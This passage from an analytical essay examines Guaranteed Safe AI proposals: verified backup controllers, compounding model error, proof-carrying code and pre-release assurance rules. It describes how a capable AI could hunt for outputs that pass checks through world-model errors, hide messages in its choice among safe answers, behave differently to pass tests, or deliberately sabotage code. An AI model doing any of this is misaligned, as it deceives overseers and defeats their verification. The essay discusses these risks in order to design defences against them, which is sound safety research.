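2. If it is now above 90, the backup takes over. The temperature rises to at most 100 before it starts to fall.

The proof covers only the next two steps and doesn't require understanding the AI. It also doesn't require knowing the tank's exact initial state, which answers another of Dickson's objections. The post describes a design of this kind, called black-box simplex, in which the verifier checks only that the backup can still recover.

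However, the proof depends on the 5-degree limit. If a stuck valve allows a rise of 7 degrees per step, the temperature can reach 104, and the proof no longer applies. The post recommends a runtime monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup when they differ. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that such monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is too strong, because it makes sense to check the assumptions of a conditional guarantee. But the monitor has to detect the error in time, and in the tank, two unexpected 7-degree rises in a row are already too much.

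The same commenter calls the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". The post gives an example from physical engineering, in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simplified model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it has no certified limit on its error, so the example doesn't settle whether such overapproximations are feasible.

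Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of an imperfect model. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Small errors therefore add up over a long run, just as they do for an agent that takes many actions. The value of ε also depends on what the AI does. A capable system might choose the unusual actions for which the model is wrong, so an ε measured on ordinary behaviour wouldn't apply.

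People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety for all of them. This avoids predicting what any one person will do, but no message is provably safe if the set includes every possible reaction to it, and excluding some reactions has to be justified with a theory of human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. The post's answer is to contain such systems and not let people interact with them directly.

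Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to success and can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety model has to cover every route. They also reply, more convincingly, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least states them openly for others to criticise.

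Part of the dispute comes from different ideas of a guarantee. Dickson accused supporters of expecting proofs of a 0% failure rate in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a rate of zero. His reply is a fair defence of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but Dickson's description better fits *Provably safe systems*, where Tegmark and Omohundro write about AGI that provably "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also complains about over-claiming, although he likes formal verification and favours a mix of approaches.

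### Proofs for models that keep changing

Developers often retrain and update their models. A certified circuit or a compact proof of accuracy covers only one set of weights, so each update requires at least another run of the verifier. Calibrated monitors also need new labelled cases. Proofs about a model's internals would therefore have to take very little work to keep current.

Checking outputs avoids much of this problem. The verifier doesn't depend on how the AI was produced, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that developers can reuse the world model and specification for later models, which spreads out the work of building them. In the tank example, the AI could change every hour and the proof would still hold. Each new plan or program would need its own proof, but the untrusted AI could supply it. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that a checker can validate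 such a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned.

Even with a fixed specification, a stronger model can search more of the permitted outputs and is more likely to find one that passes the check because the world model is wrong. It can also choose among safe outputs for its own purposes, as with the hidden messages in honest debates. If 1,024 solutions meet the specification, the choice among them can carry 10 bits, and 1,000 such choices can carry 10,000 bits, enough for a short message.

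The post's solution is to require a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit each time. Where requiring uniqueness is too strict, developers could instead limit how much information the AI's choice of answer may contain. The commenter who raised human psychology also asks what share of economically valuable work allows such proofs. Most software and nearly all writing have many acceptable versions, so the share is probably small unless developers impose an arbitrary rule for choosing one, such as taking the shortest.

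### What AI-written proofs make cheaper

Formal verification used to be expensive mainly because experts had to write the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the production of proof-carrying code into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithm.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that should meet it.
4. Prove that the code does meet it.

In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones. Completing both for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had taken enormous human effort. They expected AI to take over this work because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One program that checks proofs in the formal language Metamath is about 300 lines long, so people can trust it without trusting the author of a proof.

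AI can also break a proof into smaller ones. If a search has to try 2ⁿ candidates for a proof of length n, a proof of length 40 requires about 1.1 trillion candidates, while two proofs of length 20 require about 2.1 million in total. The hard part is finding an intermediate statement that splits the proof, and a language model's informal reasoning can help find one.

That forecast has held up well for mathematical proofs, such as the Lean proof that GPT-6 Astra helped Nelson and colleagues write. AI also helped build vibecheck, the runner-up among neural network verifiers. Dickson argued from past experience that engineers would already have such proofs if they were practical. These results have weakened that argument for software since 2024. Proving that a program meets a clear specification now takes less work, and secure software would be valuable even if nothing else in the programme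 worked.

The argument is much less affected for systems that act in the physical world. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving but argued that the greater difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. For example, a computer has checked the Lean proof about SAEs, but the theorem covers none of the SAEs in the paper. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a theorem's assumptions true of a real system or remove the worst-case difficulty of verifying neural networks.

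AI can help write the models and specifications too. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes assistants that suggest parts of a world model and look for surprising consequences or counterexamples. It argues against fully automating the work, because an untrustworthy assistant could introduce errors in its own favour. People would have to audit the result, so their time would become the main limit. Tegmark and Omohundro also want people to keep control of the specification.

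Turning a network into verifiable code is also difficult. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated tool that extracted an addition algorithm from a small trained network and wrote it in Python. His team then proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The proof covers only the Python program, so developers would have to run that program in place of the network. Addition also has an exact specification and a short algorithm. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need to be at least as capable as AGI before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code, which could be too late. They hope that separate interpretability tools will do this sooner.

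Finally, a proof has to apply to the machine someone is using. Dickson asks how a user could know that a device has the same circuits as the one in the proof and contains no hidden backdoor. Cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular program, but the hardware also has to be genuine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

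### Requiring assurance before training or release

Some supporters want to make such guarantees a legal requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues would place the burden of proof on developers once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans the sale of drugs that lack them. The comparison supports a weaker standard than proof, because drug companies rely on clinical trials, which give statistical guarantees about a finished product. A drug also can't change its behavior to pass a trial, as an AI system might.

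A rule that applied before training would be harder to satisfy because the weights wouldn't exist yet. Nobody could certify a circuit, calibrate a monitor on the model or investigate its behaviour. The developer could base a safety case on the training method, as in the debate safety case, but would have to show that training gets close to the equilibrium in the theorem. The developer could instead rely on containment that works whatever the training produces. That would require a specification of what the system must never do during training, a sound model of the computers and people around it, and evidence that the hardware matches that model.

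Such a case could use evidence from earlier models, but it would have to explain why that evidence applies to a more capable one. The pragmatic approach could help provide this evidence. If investigators established that an earlier model had deliberately sabotaged code, that would be a strong reason not to train its successor the same way. Finding no evidence of deliberate sabotage would be a much weaker reason to go ahead.
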